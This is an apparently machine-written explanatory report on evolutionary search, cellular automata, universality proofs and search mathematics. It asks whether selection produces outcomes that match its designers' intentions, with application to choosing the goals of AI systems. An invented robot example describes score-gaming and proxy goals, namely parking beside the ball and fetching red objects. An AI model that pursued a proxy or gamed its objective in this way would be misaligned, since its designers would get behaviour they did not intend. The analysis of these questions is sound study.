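# Simple Rules, Evolutionary Search and Whether the Outcome Matches What Its Designers Intended

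## What the question asks and the terms it needs

Evolutionary search is a way of finding things without designing them. A program starts with a set of candidates, makes varied copies of them, keeps the ones that do best by some measure, and repeats this process many times. Computer scientists developed working algorithms for it in the 1970s and 1980s, and engineers have since used it to find robot controllers, equations and antenna shapes. Plant and animal breeders have used a slower version for thousands of years, and natural selection follows the same process without anyone directing it.

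This report asks two separate questions about such searches. The first is whether a search that works on very simple rules can arrive at complex behaviour that nobody designed. The second is whether that behaviour must be what the people who set up the search intended. A yes to the first would not settle the second, because a search can do very well at something slightly different from what its designers had in mind. The second question matters in practice because selection might be used to give AI systems their goals. According to *Superintelligence 20*, an online reading guide to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom considers selecting digital agents for desirable values. That could work only if selecting for good results tends to produce agents with the values the designers had in mind.

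### The Game of Life

The standard example of simple rules with rich consequences is the Game of Life, which the Cambridge mathematician John Horton Conway devised and the columnist Martin Gardner made famous. It is a cellular automaton: a grid of cells, each of which updates its state by one fixed rule that looks only at its neighbours. The grid is an endless checkerboard, every cell is either live or empty, and every cell has eight neighbours, counting diagonals. Gardner (1970), in *The Game of Life, Part I*, gives the rules, which apply to all cells at once on every tick of the clock:

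- A live cell with two or three live neighbours survives.
- A live cell with four or more live neighbours dies, and so does a live cell with one or none.
- An empty cell with exactly three live neighbours becomes live.

Suppose a pattern starts with five live cells: a row of three, a fourth directly above the right end of the row, and a fifth one row higher, above the middle. On the first tick, the topmost cell and the left end of the row die because each has only one live neighbour. The other three survive. Two empty cells, one directly above the left end of the row and one directly below its middle, have exactly three live neighbours and become live, so there are again five live cells, in a new arrangement. After two ticks, the pattern is a mirror image of the original shape. After four, it has its original orientation again, one cell further down and one to the right. If nothing gets in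 its way, it will keep moving this way for ever.

Conway called this pattern the glider. No cell in it ever moves, and the rules involve only a cell and a count of its neighbours, not shapes, directions or travel. In *Emergence*, the physicist Ross McKenzie (2025) defines an emergent property as one that the whole system has but its individual parts lack, and he counts the many repetitions of a simple rule in the Game of Life as an example. He would therefore call the glider's motion emergent.

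Conway knew the rules perfectly but could not foresee what they would do. He followed another five-cell pattern, the R pentomino, for 460 ticks without finding out how it would end. Gardner reports in an addendum that others later ran it on computers and found that it settles after 1,103 ticks, having sent off six gliders and left behind small patterns that stay still or blink. Conway also conjectured that no pattern could grow without limit and offered $50 for a proof or disproof. A group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology won the money within weeks with a pattern that produces gliders endlessly.

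### What "complex" can mean

There is no agreed measure of complexity. McKenzie recounts that the journal *Science* ran eight survey articles on complex systems in 1999, and each used different properties to define the term. The choice of definition affects whether simple rules count as producing complex behaviour, as the R pentomino shows.

A thing can be complex in the sense that it takes a long description to specify. The debris at tick 1,103 is hardly complex in this sense, since "start with these five cells, apply these rules 1,103 times" specifies it completely. The debris, or at least the history that led to it, is more complex in the sense of having many interacting parts. It is most complex in the sense of being hard to predict, since Conway knew the starting cells and the rules but still had to run them to find out the result.

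For cellular automata, the interesting sense is unpredictability, meaning that there is no quicker way to learn what a rule will do than to run it. For evolved programs and living organisms, it makes more sense to ask about interacting parts, especially parts that together do a job none of them does alone. Description length matters most in calculations about search, because the length of a candidate's description determines how many candidates there are.

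The Game of Life is an example of that last point. It belongs to a family of automata with the same grid and the same two states, in which a cell's next state depends only on its present state and its number of live neighbours. That number ranges from zero to eight, so a rule needs nine yes-or-no entries for live cells and nine for empty ones. Kee and McCrum (2026), in *Temporal Retention of Information as a Biosignature*, write the Game of Life as a table of these 18 entries. It is one of 2<sup>18</sup>, or 262,144, possible rules, and it can carry out any computation an idealised computer can. Each further entry in the table would double the number of possible rules.

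### One generation of an evolutionary search

*From Evolutionary Computation to the Evolution of Things* (Eiben and Smith, 2015), a review of the field, gives a worked example of finding a formula that fits a set of measurements. Each candidate formula is written as a branching tree, with an operation such as "plus" at every fork and a number or variable at every tip.

1. **Population.** The program holds 100 formulas. At the very beginning they can be random.
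2. **Scoring.** It adds up each formula's prediction errors over all the data points. The smaller the total error, the higher the score.
3. **Selection.** It draws 50 formulas as parents, with chances proportional to their scores. A poor formula can still get through, but rarely.
4. **Copying and recombination.** It pairs the parents at random. Each pair yields two offspring, which are copies of the parents with a randomly chosen branch swapped between them.
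5. **Mutation.** In each of the 50 offspring it replaces one branch with a new random one.
6. **Replacement.** The 50 offspring and their 50 parents make up the next population, and the program returns to the scoring step.

Some versions of evolutionary search keep only the top-scoring fraction of candidates at the selection step. This speeds up the search but tends to leave a population of near-identical candidates. If several quite different kinds of candidate score well, the search may drop most of those kinds early.

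The tree in this example is the genotype, the heritable description that the program varies. The phenotype is what the genotype produces when someone runs or grows it, in this case a model that makes predictions. The distinction matters because variation acts on genotypes while scoring acts on phenotypes, and a small change to a genotype can greatly change its phenotype. In the Game of Life family, the genotype would be the table of 18 entries and the phenotype would be whatever the grid does under it. Changing one entry of Conway's table, so that an empty cell with six live neighbours also becomes live, gives the rule known as HighLife. Under HighLife, there is a small pattern that copies itself within twelve ticks.

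Conway found his rules through something like a search. According to Gardner, he settled on them after a long period of experimentation, with three aims: no starting pattern should have a simple proof that it grows without limit, some patterns should appear to grow without limit, and some simple patterns should change for a long time before they vanish, freeze or fall into a cycle. He judged each rule by watching what it did. In an automated search, someone has to build in a way to judge the results. Eiben and Smith point out that only two components of a standard evolutionary algorithm depend on the problem, the conversion of genotype into phenotype and the scoring. The designers therefore have to express most of what they want through those two components.

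### Searches with a target, and natural selection

A selection criterion is whatever actually decides which candidates stay in the population. When designers write it as a score, it is called a fitness function. The actual criterion can differ from what the designers believe they wrote.

Natural selection also has a criterion, though nobody wrote it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Darwin's leading idea as follows: traits vary at random, some variants happen to give their bearers an advantage, and those bearers live to have more offspring, which inherit the trait. An evolutionary algorithm calculates fitness as a number before selection and uses it to select, whereas in nature, according to Eiben and Smith, an observer works out fitness afterwards from who survived and reproduced.

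Some computer experiments resemble nature in this respect. The International Society for Artificial Life uses the term "explicit fitness" for systems that replicate candidates according to a set score, and "implicit fitness" for systems such as Avida, in which the rules specify only when a program may reproduce and the population shifts towards whatever reproduces most. Avida's designers still chose those rules and may have had hopes for them. A wild population has no designers, so there is no intention for the outcome to match. Talking about what evolution "wanted" obscures this difference and makes natural history look like better evidence about designers' intentions than it can be, although natural history does bear on one part of the question.

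### Two places where a mismatch can enter

We can distinguish the designers' intention, the selection criterion, the mechanism that evolves, and how that mechanism behaves under new conditions. A mismatch is a difference between the evolved outcome and the intention, whether or not the outcome scores well.

*The Basics*, a chapter of the textbook *Neuroevolution* (Risi, Tang, Ha and colleagues, 2025), introduces evolutionary algorithms with a robot that should learn to fetch a ball and is scored on how close it gets. The example is only a teaching sketch, but it extends easily into an invented case with both kinds of mismatch.

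Suppose the designers want a robot that brings a ball back to its owner in any ordinary room. They score each candidate by its distance from the ball at the end of a trial. After some generations, the best robot drives straight to the ball and parks beside it, earning a perfect score without moving the ball. The search found a robot that meets the criterion, but the criterion doesn't measure what the designers wanted. More trials, or more varied ones, would not help, because a robot that parks beside the ball scores well in all of them.

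The designers then change the score to measure how close the ball is to its owner at the end. Assume that this captures exactly what they want. Every trial uses a red ball on a grey floor, with nothing else red in sight. One controller that evolves can recognise balls. Another heads for the nearest red patch and pushes it to the owner. The two robots behave identically in every trial and get identical scores, so selection doesn't favour either one. If the second kind takes over the population, the designers will see nothing wrong until somebody leaves a red slipper on the carpet and the robot delivers it. Redness was a proxy, a feature that accompanied success during selection but not under other conditions. More varied trials would have helped in this case.

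The slipper problem can arise without any designers. *Thou Art Godshatter*, an essay by the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, observes that natural selection favors genes only by how many copies they leave, yet humans find sex pleasant whether or not it can lead to children. For most of human history the pleasure and the children went together, but contraception separated them. Natural history can therefore show mechanisms no longer serving the criterion that selected them, but it cannot show a criterion misstating an intention, because natural selection has no intentions.

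An outcome can surprise its designers and still match what they intended. Eiben and Smith list the ability to produce unexpected results among the attractions of evolutionary algorithms, and one of their examples is an antenna for NASA's ST5 spacecraft. The search tried thousands of designs, many with odd structures that experts would have been unlikely to draw, and one of the evolved antennas flew. NASA wanted an antenna that met its requirements and cared little how it looked.

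### The argument under test

The reason to expect mismatches, and not just allow for them, is a counting argument, in which we infer that the intended outcome is improbable because there are so many unintended ones. The argument has three premises and a conclusion.

1. Selection responds only to the score, or in nature to survival and reproduction.
2. Many different systems score well.
3. Few of those systems are what the designers wanted.
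4. So the search is unlikely to arrive at an intended system unless the designers steer it.

Steering means anything the designers add to make the intended outcome more likely, such as staged rewards, varied tests, chosen environments or inspection of the candidates.

Premise 1 holds almost by construction in ordinary algorithms, where, as Eiben and Smith write, selection operators "only consider fitness information". But the choice of genotype, the starting population and the kind of mutation together determine which candidates are ever scored, and a designer's preferences can influence the search through these choices. The best place to look for this influence is in searches where a language model writes the new variants, since the model's training on human work shapes the candidates before they are scored.

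To test premise 2, researchers need to run the same search many times with one criterion, then examine whether the winners work in the same way. Cellular automata and self-copying programs suit this well because researchers can inspect every step. Laboratory populations of microbes allow a rougher version of the test. If separate runs kept converging on a single mechanism, that would count against the premise for that task.

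Premise 3 is harder to test fairly. Collected reports of unintended solutions prove that some high-scoring solutions are unwanted and that real searches find them. They cannot establish how often this happens, because people write up the surprises and forget the runs that went as planned. Breeding provides better evidence when breeders stated their aim beforehand and somebody recorded what else changed in the animals. Whether the premise holds also depends on how narrowly the designers define success. Many antenna shapes would have been acceptable, but a designer who wants a robot to fetch balls *because* it recognises them rules out most of the robots that pass the test.

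The step to the conclusion needs its own support. A large number of unintended outcomes makes the intended one improbable only if the search finds high scorers of each kind roughly in proportion to how many there are, and some may be far easier to reach than others. Calculations about how searches move through a space of possibilities can settle whether this condition holds, at least in simplified cases, but proofs about simple rules cannot, because they establish only what exists in the space. The qualification about steering can be tested directly by running the search with and without the added help and counting how often each version ends where the designers wanted.

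## What has been proved about simple rules

The strongest results about simple rules concern universality. A system is universal if it can carry out any computation that any computer can, given the right starting pattern and enough time and space. The standard of comparison is the Turing machine, an idealised computer that Alan Turing described in 1936. A head moves along an endless tape of symbols, and a finite table determines what it writes, which way it moves and when it stops, or "halts". A universal Turing machine can imitate any other from a description written on its tape. To prove that a cellular automaton is universal, mathematicians show how to translate any Turing machine into a starting pattern whose later states track the machine's steps.

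Cotler, Hongler and Hudcová (2025), in *Self-replication and Computational Universality*, require an encoder that turns the input into a starting pattern and a decoder that reads the answer off the grid. Both must be computationally simpler than the computation credited to the automaton. Otherwise the encoder could solve the problem while preparing the pattern, and the proof would not show that the automaton can solve it.

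### A computer inside the Game of Life

In the Game of Life, gliders can serve as signals. The pattern that won Conway's $50 is a glider gun, which emits a glider every 30 ticks. Myreen and Carneiro (2025), in *GOL in GOL in HOL*, explain how to build logic gates from such streams. A stream represents a string of bits, with 1 for a glider and 0 for a gap. If streams *a* and *b* cross so that gliders that meet destroy each other, a glider in *a* survives only where *b* has a gap, so what remains of *a* represents "*a* and not *b*".

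If *a* comes straight from a gun and has no gaps, the output is "not *b*", which makes a NOT gate. Crossing a stream *a* with that output gives "*a* and not (not *b*)", which is "*a* and *b*". Every logic circuit can be built from NOT and AND.

Logic gates alone do not make a universal computer, because a fixed circuit has a fixed amount of memory. *Implementation of logical functions in the Game of Life* credits Conway with showing that a universal Turing machine can be built in the game. Myreen and Carneiro built a circuit in the Game of Life that runs the Game of Life. It represents each simulated cell with a block of 3,150 by 3,150 cells. Wires bring in the states of the eight neighbouring blocks, and adders count the live ones. A loop of moving patterns acts as a clock, and each simulated tick takes 35,160 ticks of the underlying game.

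### Rule 110

Rule 110 is simpler still. It belongs to the elementary cellular automata, in which the cells form a single row, each cell is 0 or 1, and its next state depends only on itself and its two neighbours. There are eight possible neighbourhoods, hence 2<sup>8</sup>, or 256, rules. This is the whole of Rule 110:

| Left, centre, right | 111 | 110 | 101 | 100 | 011 | 010 | 001 | 000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
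| New centre | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The bottom row is the number 110 in binary. Under this rule, a 0 becomes 1 if its right neighbour is 1, a 1 becomes 0 if both its neighbours are 1, and nothing else changes.

The physicist Stephen Wolfram suspected by 1985 that this rule was universal. Wolfram Science, the website of his book *A New Kind of Science*, recounts that he later gave the problem to a young assistant, Matthew Cook. After a few months Cook was increasingly convinced that nobody would ever prove it. Wolfram insisted that he keep trying, and Cook made his breakthrough in 1994, using design software he had written for the purpose.

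Cook (2009), in *A Concrete View of Rule 110 Computation*, lays the proof out as a chain of translations:

1. **From a Turing machine to a tag system.** A tag system repeatedly deletes a fixed number of symbols from the front of a string and adds new ones at the end. The first deleted symbol determines what it adds.
2. **From a tag system to a cyclic tag system.** Cook invented this device for the proof. It has a tape of 0s and 1s and a list of strings that it goes through in rotation. At each step it deletes the first symbol on the tape. If that symbol was a 1, it appends the current string, and if it was a 0, it appends nothing. Suppose the tape is 10 and the list is 01, 1. The first step deletes the 1 and appends 01, leaving 001. The second deletes a 0 and leaves 01.
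3. **From a cyclic tag system to Rule 110.** Small patterns travel across a repeating background in Rule 110, much as gliders do in the Game of Life. Patterns in the middle of the row encode the tape, and a stream from the right carries the list of strings over and over. The first symbol on the tape determines whether a collision destroys the next string or lets it through. A regular stream from the left fixes newly added symbols in place.

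The starting row in this proof is infinite, with one pattern repeating forever to the left and another to the right. Wolfram Science gives an example in which the repeating blocks are each more than 3,000 cells wide. According to the Esolang wiki page *Rule 110*, nobody has shown that the rule is universal when the starting pattern is finite. The encoding is intricate, but Cotler and colleagues traced the whole chain and proved that the encoder and decoder need only polynomial time, which grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length.

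### Simpler parts, and reading structure from the table

*A repeating sequence of simple rules creates a universal computer* (Noronha, October 2026) shows that a row of cells can be a universal computer without any cell following a rule as complex as Rule 110. Noronha divides the row into blocks of three cells. The first cell in each block follows Rule 36 and becomes 1 only if both neighbours differ from it. The second follows Rule 37, which is the same except that a 0 between two 0s also becomes 1. The third follows Rule 5 and becomes 1 only if both neighbours are 0. Each rule treats left and right alike and, used alone, soon produces a pattern that freezes or oscillates.

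If the block 100 stands for a 0 and the block 000 for a 1, three steps of the mixture equal one step of Rule 110. For example, a row of encoded 1s is all zeros. Every block is 011 after one step and 100 after both two and three steps, so the encoded 1s have become encoded 0s, as the first entry in the table requires. Because the match is exact for every neighbourhood, Cook's proof also applies to the mixture.

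Noronha also ran the mixture from random starts on large rings of cells. Between 91% and 100% of runs settled into Rule 110's behaviour, so that behaviour does not depend on a carefully encoded start. However, running Rule 110 on random data is far from doing a useful computation. The mixture is also not simpler overall. By Noronha's measure, it takes more information to describe than Rule 110 does, and part of the complexity has moved from the rule into the arrangement.

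Cook's proof took years of work on one rule. A method for reading a rule's behaviour from its table would help, and *How Local Rules Generate Emergent Structure in Cellular Automata* (Pita, 2026) offers one for a single feature. An input to a rule sometimes makes no difference. In Rule 18, for instance, a 1 becomes 0 whatever its neighbours are. The updates of two adjacent cells share two inputs, and Pita calls the updates coupled if a shared input matters to both. Together, the two updates read four cells, which have 16 possible settings, and Pita counts the settings in which coupling is impossible.

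Rule 18 has five such settings, and in one simulation 26.1% of adjacent pairs were uncoupled. Rule 30, whose output looks just as random, has none, and no uncoupled pairs appeared. The 256 rules fall into 88 groups when mirror images and swaps of 0 and 1 count as the same rule. Across those groups, the number of such settings and the simulated share of uncoupled pairs had a rank correlation of 0.89, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

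That figure is a little less impressive than it looks, because the share of uncoupled pairs is by definition how often the counted settings occur. Pita also reports that the count does not predict how complex a rule's behaviour is. Rules 110 and 30 both score zero. The method shows where a table allows neighbouring cells to update independently, but Wolfram could not have used it to pick out a promising rule.

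### What no general procedure can decide

Universality makes some questions about a system's behaviour undecidable. Turing proved that no program can decide, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually halt. If such a program, H, existed, someone could write a program D that takes the text of any program and uses H to determine whether that program halts when given its own text as input. D loops for ever if H outputs yes, and halts if H outputs no. When D is run on its own text, either output from H is wrong, so H cannot exist.

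Cook's translation extends this limit to Rule 110. His starting row eventually produces the string 01101001101000 if and only if the Turing machine it encodes halts. A procedure that determined, for every starting row, whether that string will ever appear would therefore solve the halting problem. No such procedure exists, even though all eight entries in the rule's table are known.

Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, extends the limit to almost any behaviour someone might want. If a property concerns only what a program outputs, such as "always returns the correct sum", and some programs have it while others lack it, then no procedure can decide for every program whether it has that property.

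The proof turns a checker for the property into a solution of the halting problem. A program that never outputs anything lacks the property "always returns the correct sum", but some program G has it. For any machine M, we can write a new program that first runs M and then, if M halts, does whatever G does. The new program returns correct sums if M halts and returns nothing if M runs forever. A perfect checker for correct sums could therefore be used to determine whether M halts, which no program can do for every M. If the program that never outputs anything has the property being checked, the same argument works for the opposite property.

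Rice's theorem applies to an evolutionary search when the candidates are programs in a universal language and the designers care about their outputs on all possible inputs. In that case, no procedure can correctly sort every possible candidate into wanted and unwanted. The theorem does not cover questions about a program's text, such as its length, or about what the program does in its first thousand steps.

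### Computational irreducibility

Anyone can find out what happens in those first thousand steps by running them, but there may be no way to find out with substantially less work. Wolfram calls a process with no such shortcut computationally irreducible. McKenzie notes that philosophers distinguish what is impossible to predict in principle from what is only difficult to predict in practice. Irreducibility over a finite run makes prediction difficult only in practice.

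A theorem about Rule 110 comes close to irreducibility. Neary (2008) shows that predicting *t* steps of the rule is P-complete, which means that every problem a computer can solve in polynomial time can be translated into a prediction about Rule 110. If many processors working in parallel could make these predictions dramatically faster than running the rule step by step, they could also speed up the solution of every one of those problems. Computer scientists widely expect that this is impossible, but nobody has proved it, and even a proof would not rule out smaller speedups.

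Wolfram conjectures more broadly that almost any process that does not look obviously simple is as powerful as a universal computer, and is therefore irreducible. The few universality proofs are examples that fit this conjecture, but much is still unproved. Rule 30's output looks random, for example, yet in March 2026 Pita still listed basic facts about its structure as open problems.

Irreducibility also does not make every question about a system hard. For example, a lone glider's position is easy to predict even under a universal rule. After four million ticks, it will be exactly a million cells further along its diagonal.

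### Whether evolved systems can be checked

The theorems rule out a procedure that correctly determines what every evolved system will do, but they allow for a proof about any particular system and for a checker that sometimes returns "don't know". Designers who can discard candidate systems could keep only those for which the checker finds a proof.

Mathematicians have proved difficult results about universal rules. No algorithm can determine, for every rule on a two-dimensional grid, whether some pattern has no possible predecessor, but computer searches have found such patterns in the Game of Life. In *The Ultimate Fate of Life Is Not Shared*, Gan, Li and Zhu (2026) constructed a finite pattern for the game that can still occur after any number of ticks, as can the same pattern rotated by 90 degrees. But no grid that can still occur after arbitrarily many ticks contains both patterns,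 however far apart they are.

The proof works backwards in time. All sufficiently distant ancestors of the first pattern contain a long vertical lane of cells in a fixed sequence, and those of the rotated pattern contain a horizontal lane. If both patterns were present, the lanes would cross at some earlier time and some cell would need two different values at once, which is impossible. A computer checked two of the local steps, and an ordinary mathematical argument extended them to unlimited time.

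The theorems do not apply to finite systems. Pita's simulations used rings of 101 cells, which have 2<sup>101</sup>, or about 2.5 × 10<sup>30</sup>, possible states. A deterministic system with finitely many states must eventually repeat itself, so a procedure can in principle determine whether a given state will ever occur, although the cycle may be far too long to follow in practice.

Systems can also be built so that they are easy to check. Myreen and Carneiro proved their Game of Life circuit correct in a proof assistant, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows logically. This was possible because the circuit is made of separate gates with defined inputs and outputs. They verified each type of gate on its own, then proved a theorem about what happens when one gate's output feeds another's input. An evolved circuit need not have such clearly separated parts, since scoring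 on performance alone does not reward them. This is a good reason to expect evolved systems to be harder to check than designed ones, but the difficulty is one of engineering, not undecidability. Verification also shows only that a system meets its specification, which, like a score, can fail to capture what the designers intended.

### Existing and being found

A universality proof usually shows how to construct a starting pattern for a given computation by hand, but not whether a search would find it. In *Emergent Models*, Bocchese, Giacobbo and colleagues (2026) train cellular automata and similar systems by evolutionary search. They prove that some of these systems can compute any computable function by changing only the starting state, while the rule stays fixed. But they write that universality "says nothing about trainability or efficiency". Their experiments use much simpler systems,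 with 20 to 300 parameters, and do not rely on the theorem.

An evolutionary search can find components that a person then assembles into a larger pattern. Guttesen (2026), in *Game of Life on Archimedean Lattices*, played the game on grids made of more than one kind of tile. On one of them, an evolutionary algorithm found a pattern called a bouncer, and Guttesen combined four bouncers into a gun that emits a glider every 276 ticks. This is a single success, so we can't tell from it how often such a search will work.

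A proof can show in advance that a search will fail. For example, Noronha cites a proof that no single two-state rule can always tell whether a row began with more 1s or more 0s. Universality also doesn't guarantee self-replication. Cotler and colleagues constructed a universal automaton in which nothing beyond trivial copying can replicate itself. Its computing heads mark the cells they leave, and any head that enters another's territory halts, so no head can pass on the information needed to build a copy. It is unknown whether Rule 110 allows self-replication.

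Universality gives the counting argument a quick proof that unwanted high scorers exist. If a program passes a finite set of tests, changing its output on one input outside those tests gives another program with the same score, and there are infinitely many ways to make such a change. But there are also infinitely many programs that do exactly what the designers wanted, because anyone can pad a correct program with steps that have no effect. Premise 3 is that few high scorers are what the designers wanted. Since both groups are infinite, "few" has a clear meaning only when somebody limits the length of the programs or specifies how likely the search is to try each of them.

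## The mathematics of search in a large space of outcomes

We can clarify "few" in premise 3 by weighting each outcome by its reachability, the probability that a given search ends there. These probabilities add up to at most 1, however many outcomes there are. They depend on the starting population, the kinds of mutation and how genotypes turn into phenotypes, as well as the score.

### The argument as a probability

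Suppose a search has produced something that passes selection. The probability that it is an intended outcome is:

*P*(intended, given that it passes) = total reachability of the intended outcomes that pass ÷ total reachability of all outcomes that pass

If 10 of 1,000 passing outcomes are intended and all 1,000 are equally likely to be reached, a search that finds a passing outcome has a 1% chance of finding an intended one. If each intended outcome is 100 times as likely to be reached as each of the others, the intended outcomes have a total weight of 10 × 100 = 1,000 against 990, and the chance rises to about 50%. If each is one hundredth as likely, the chance falls to about 0.01%.

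The odds of an intended outcome are therefore the ratio of intended to unintended outcomes, multiplied by the ratio of their average reachability. The counting argument assumes that the second ratio is 1. Its conclusion can still hold if that assumption is somewhat wrong, provided intended outcomes are extremely rare, so we need to know how much reachability varies in real searches and which outcomes are easier to reach.

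### How selection beats blind sampling

A huge space does not by itself make a rare outcome hard to reach. Richard Dawkins illustrated this in *The Blind Watchmaker* (1986) with a program that searches for a line from *Hamlet*, "METHINKS IT IS LIKE A WEASEL". The line has 28 characters, each of which can be any of 27 symbols (26 letters and the space), so there are 27<sup>28</sup>, or about 10<sup>40</sup>, possible lines. Picking out one of them takes 28 × log<sub>2</sub> 27, or about 133 bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question that halves the possibilities.

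A monkey typing random 28-character lines on a 27-key keyboard would need about 10<sup>40</sup> attempts to produce a particular line. Martin, Camargo and Louis (2024), in *Bias in the arrival of variation can dominate over natural selection*, describe a version of the search in which each letter stays fixed once it is right. Each letter then takes 27 random keystrokes on average, so the whole line takes about 28 × 27 = 756. An extra character would multiply the number of possible lines by 27 but add only about 27 keystrokes to this search.

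Evolutionary searches usually keep or discard whole candidates, not single letters. A rough bound on their speed comes from an imaginary population large enough to contain every possible line in equal numbers. In each generation, the program keeps the best-scoring fifth and copies it to refill the population. This multiplies the target's share by at most five, a gain of log<sub>2</sub> 5, or about 2.3 bits. Raising that share from one in 27<sup>28</sup> to the whole population therefore takes at least 58 generations.

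This bound assumes that chance plays no part and that only selection changes a line's share. A real program with 100 lines needs mutation to produce the target at all. Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, trace limits of this kind to work by Motoo Kimura in 1961 and R. P. Worden in 1995, and show that evolution can exceed them.

Hledík and colleagues measure information by how much selection changes the probabilities of different evolutionary results, compared with the same population evolving without selection. They prove that an asexual population of *N* individuals can gain at most *N* times the cost of selection in each generation. This cost measures how unequally the individuals reproduce. When only the best fifth reproduce, it is log<sub>2</sub> 5, the same 2.3 bits as before, but the limit is now *N* times higher. For a population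 of 100 lines, the limit is about 230 bits a generation, more than the whole *Hamlet* line requires.

A population approaches that ceiling of *N* bits per unit of cost only when selection on each gene is weak. If only the carriers of a new variant may reproduce, the variant takes over in one generation, but the population gains just one bit per unit of cost, as in the older limits. Much of the effect of strong selection is to make a variant spread faster, which does not change the final result. *On Non-Random Mating, Adaptive Evolution, and Information Theory* credits David MacKay with showing that populations gain information faster when they recombine their genes through sex. The figure of 2.3 bits is therefore a reasonable guide to a search that selects strongly and copies candidates whole, but it does not apply to evolution in general.

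### Why the score needs structure

The *Hamlet* line is also easy to find because every correct letter raises the score, whatever the other letters are. Martin and colleagues consider this a weakness, because the example needs a score that rises through a long series of intermediate steps.

Peck and Waxman (2025), in *How can we measure the information created by natural selection?*, discuss a standard model in which researchers can set how strongly the sites in a genome interact. If the sites do not interact, the population always reaches the best possible genotype. Starting from a random genome of 5 million DNA sites, it has to change about three-quarters of them to get there. If every site interacts with every other, evolution from the same start stops after only about 17 beneficial mutations, at a genotype that no single change can improve. About one site in 300,000 has changed, and the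 rest of the sequence is still random.

At this point, any change at any site would lower fitness, even though selection has left nearly all of the sequence unchanged. So when every part of an evolved system is necessary, we cannot infer that selection built each part for its present role.

The no free lunch theorems, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997, cover a more extreme case, in which every possible way of assigning scores to a finite set of candidates has equal weight. Any two search methods that never test the same candidate twice perform equally well on average across these assignments.

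Suppose there are three candidates, A, B and C, and each scores 0 or 1, which gives eight possible assignments of scores. If a search tests A and gets a 1, four assignments remain. B scores 1 in two of them, and so does C. The same is true if A scores 0. Earlier results therefore give no reason to test one remaining candidate before another.

In most of these assignments, similar candidates have unrelated scores, so a line with 27 correct letters would be no better a starting point than gibberish. The theorems therefore do not show that search fails on problems where similar candidates tend to have similar scores. In *Counting Arguments and AI*, Gyges makes this point with the proteins for seeing red and green, which are about 96% similar, so evolution can make one from the other without starting from scratch.

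Gyges gives the same reply to creationist arguments that evolution could never find a working protein and to counting arguments about the goals of AI systems. It is a good answer to the creationists, who doubt that a search can find anything that works. In this report's counting argument, the search does find something that works, and the question is which of the many working outcomes it will be. A score with a smooth slope helps the search climb, but slopes may also lead to the unintended outcomes.

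### What the score leaves out

Rappeport and Nitzan (2025), in *Fitness and Overfitness*, use a simple equation for selection that makes clear what it can and cannot settle:

*x*<sub>i</sub>(next generation) ∝ *x*<sub>i</sub>(now) × *f*<sub>i</sub>

Here *x*<sub>i</sub> is the share of type *i* in the population and *f*<sub>i</sub> is its fitness. The equation has the same form as Bayes's rule for updating beliefs. A type's share corresponds to a hypothesis's probability, and its fitness corresponds to how well that hypothesis predicted the evidence. Selection does not change the ratio between two types that always have equal fitness, just as evidence does not change the odds between two hypotheses that predict it equally well.

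Of the two ball-fetching robots, one recognises balls and the other pushes the nearest red patch. If the population starts with one ball-recogniser for every 50 red-seekers, and every trial uses a red ball, selection will never change that ratio. In a finite population, chance will eventually eliminate one type, and mutation may produce one more often than the other, but the score contains no information about which type the designers wanted.

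*Global geometry of the genotype-phenotype map illuminates a trade-off* (2026) builds this gap into a model of evolution. Each genotype produces a phenotype with many components, partly at random, and its fitness is the total probability of getting a few "focal" components right. Selection does not directly favor producing the same complete phenotype each time. Other features can still change under selection if they share genes with the focal ones, as animal breeders often find, but the designers have no reason to expect those changes to go in the direction they want.

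In the example of 10 intended outcomes among 1,000, all equally reachable, the missing information is the log<sub>2</sub> 100, or about 6.6 bits, needed to narrow the 1,000 down to the 10. This is far less than the 133 bits in the *Hamlet* line. By the rough bound above, three rounds of keeping the best fifth could be enough if the designers had a test that separated the 10 from the other 990. Without such a test, more selection on the original score will not help, and the 6.6 bits have to come from somewhere else, such as the starting population or the way the search generates variants.

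### Why simple outcomes turn up more often

A search can generate some variants far more often than others, even if its mutations are completely random. Suppose the monkey types computer programs instead of lines of text. On a keyboard with *M* keys, the probability of typing a particular string of 1,000 digits directly is 1/*M*<sup>1,000</sup>. But if the string just repeats 01, the 21-character program "print '01' 500 times;" produces it, and the probability of typing that program is 1/*M*<sup>21</sup>. Martin and colleagues argue that evolution resembles the monkey typing programs, because mutations alter genotypes, which development then turns into phenotypes.

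The length of the shortest program that produces a given output is the output's Kolmogorov complexity. No procedure can compute it exactly for every output, but file-compression methods give usable estimates. Dingle, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Input–output maps are strongly biased towards simple outputs*, derive a bound on the probability *P*(*x*) that a random input produces the output *x*:

*P*(*x*) ≲ 2<sup>−*aK*(*x*) − *b*</sup>

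*K*(*x*) is the estimated complexity of *x*, and *a* and *b* are constants that depend on the system but not on *x*. If *a* is 1, each additional bit of complexity halves the upper bound on an output's probability, and 20 more bits divide it by about a million.

The bound is an upper limit on an output's probability, so a simple output can still be rare. *Generic predictions of output probability based on complexities of inputs and outputs* (2019) shows that outputs with probabilities far below the bound come from unusually simple inputs. There are few simple inputs, so these outputs can account for only a small share of the total probability.

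In *Bounding phenotype transition probabilities via conditional complexity*, Dingle, Hagolani and colleagues (2025) list conditions under which researchers expect this bias. The system should have many possible outputs, far more inputs than outputs, and a simple rule connecting them. The outputs also should not look random without being so, like the digits of π, because compression methods would then overestimate their complexity. Nobody yet knows exactly which systems have the bias.

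A simple phenotype often depends on only a few positions in the genotype. The other positions can vary without changing the phenotype, so many genotypes produce it. A complicated phenotype needs particular values at most positions, so few genotypes produce it.

### How large the bias is

In *Symmetry and simplicity spontaneously emerge from the algorithmic nature of evolution*, Johnston, Dingle and colleagues (2022) measured how easily evolution reaches different outcomes with exactly the same score. They evolved sets of square tiles that stick together by their edges, a simplified model of how proteins assemble into larger complexes. The genotype lists the sticky edges on each kind of tile, and the phenotype is the shape the tiles form. Fitness was highest for shapes made of exactly 16 tiles, and all 13,079,255 such shapes were equally fit.

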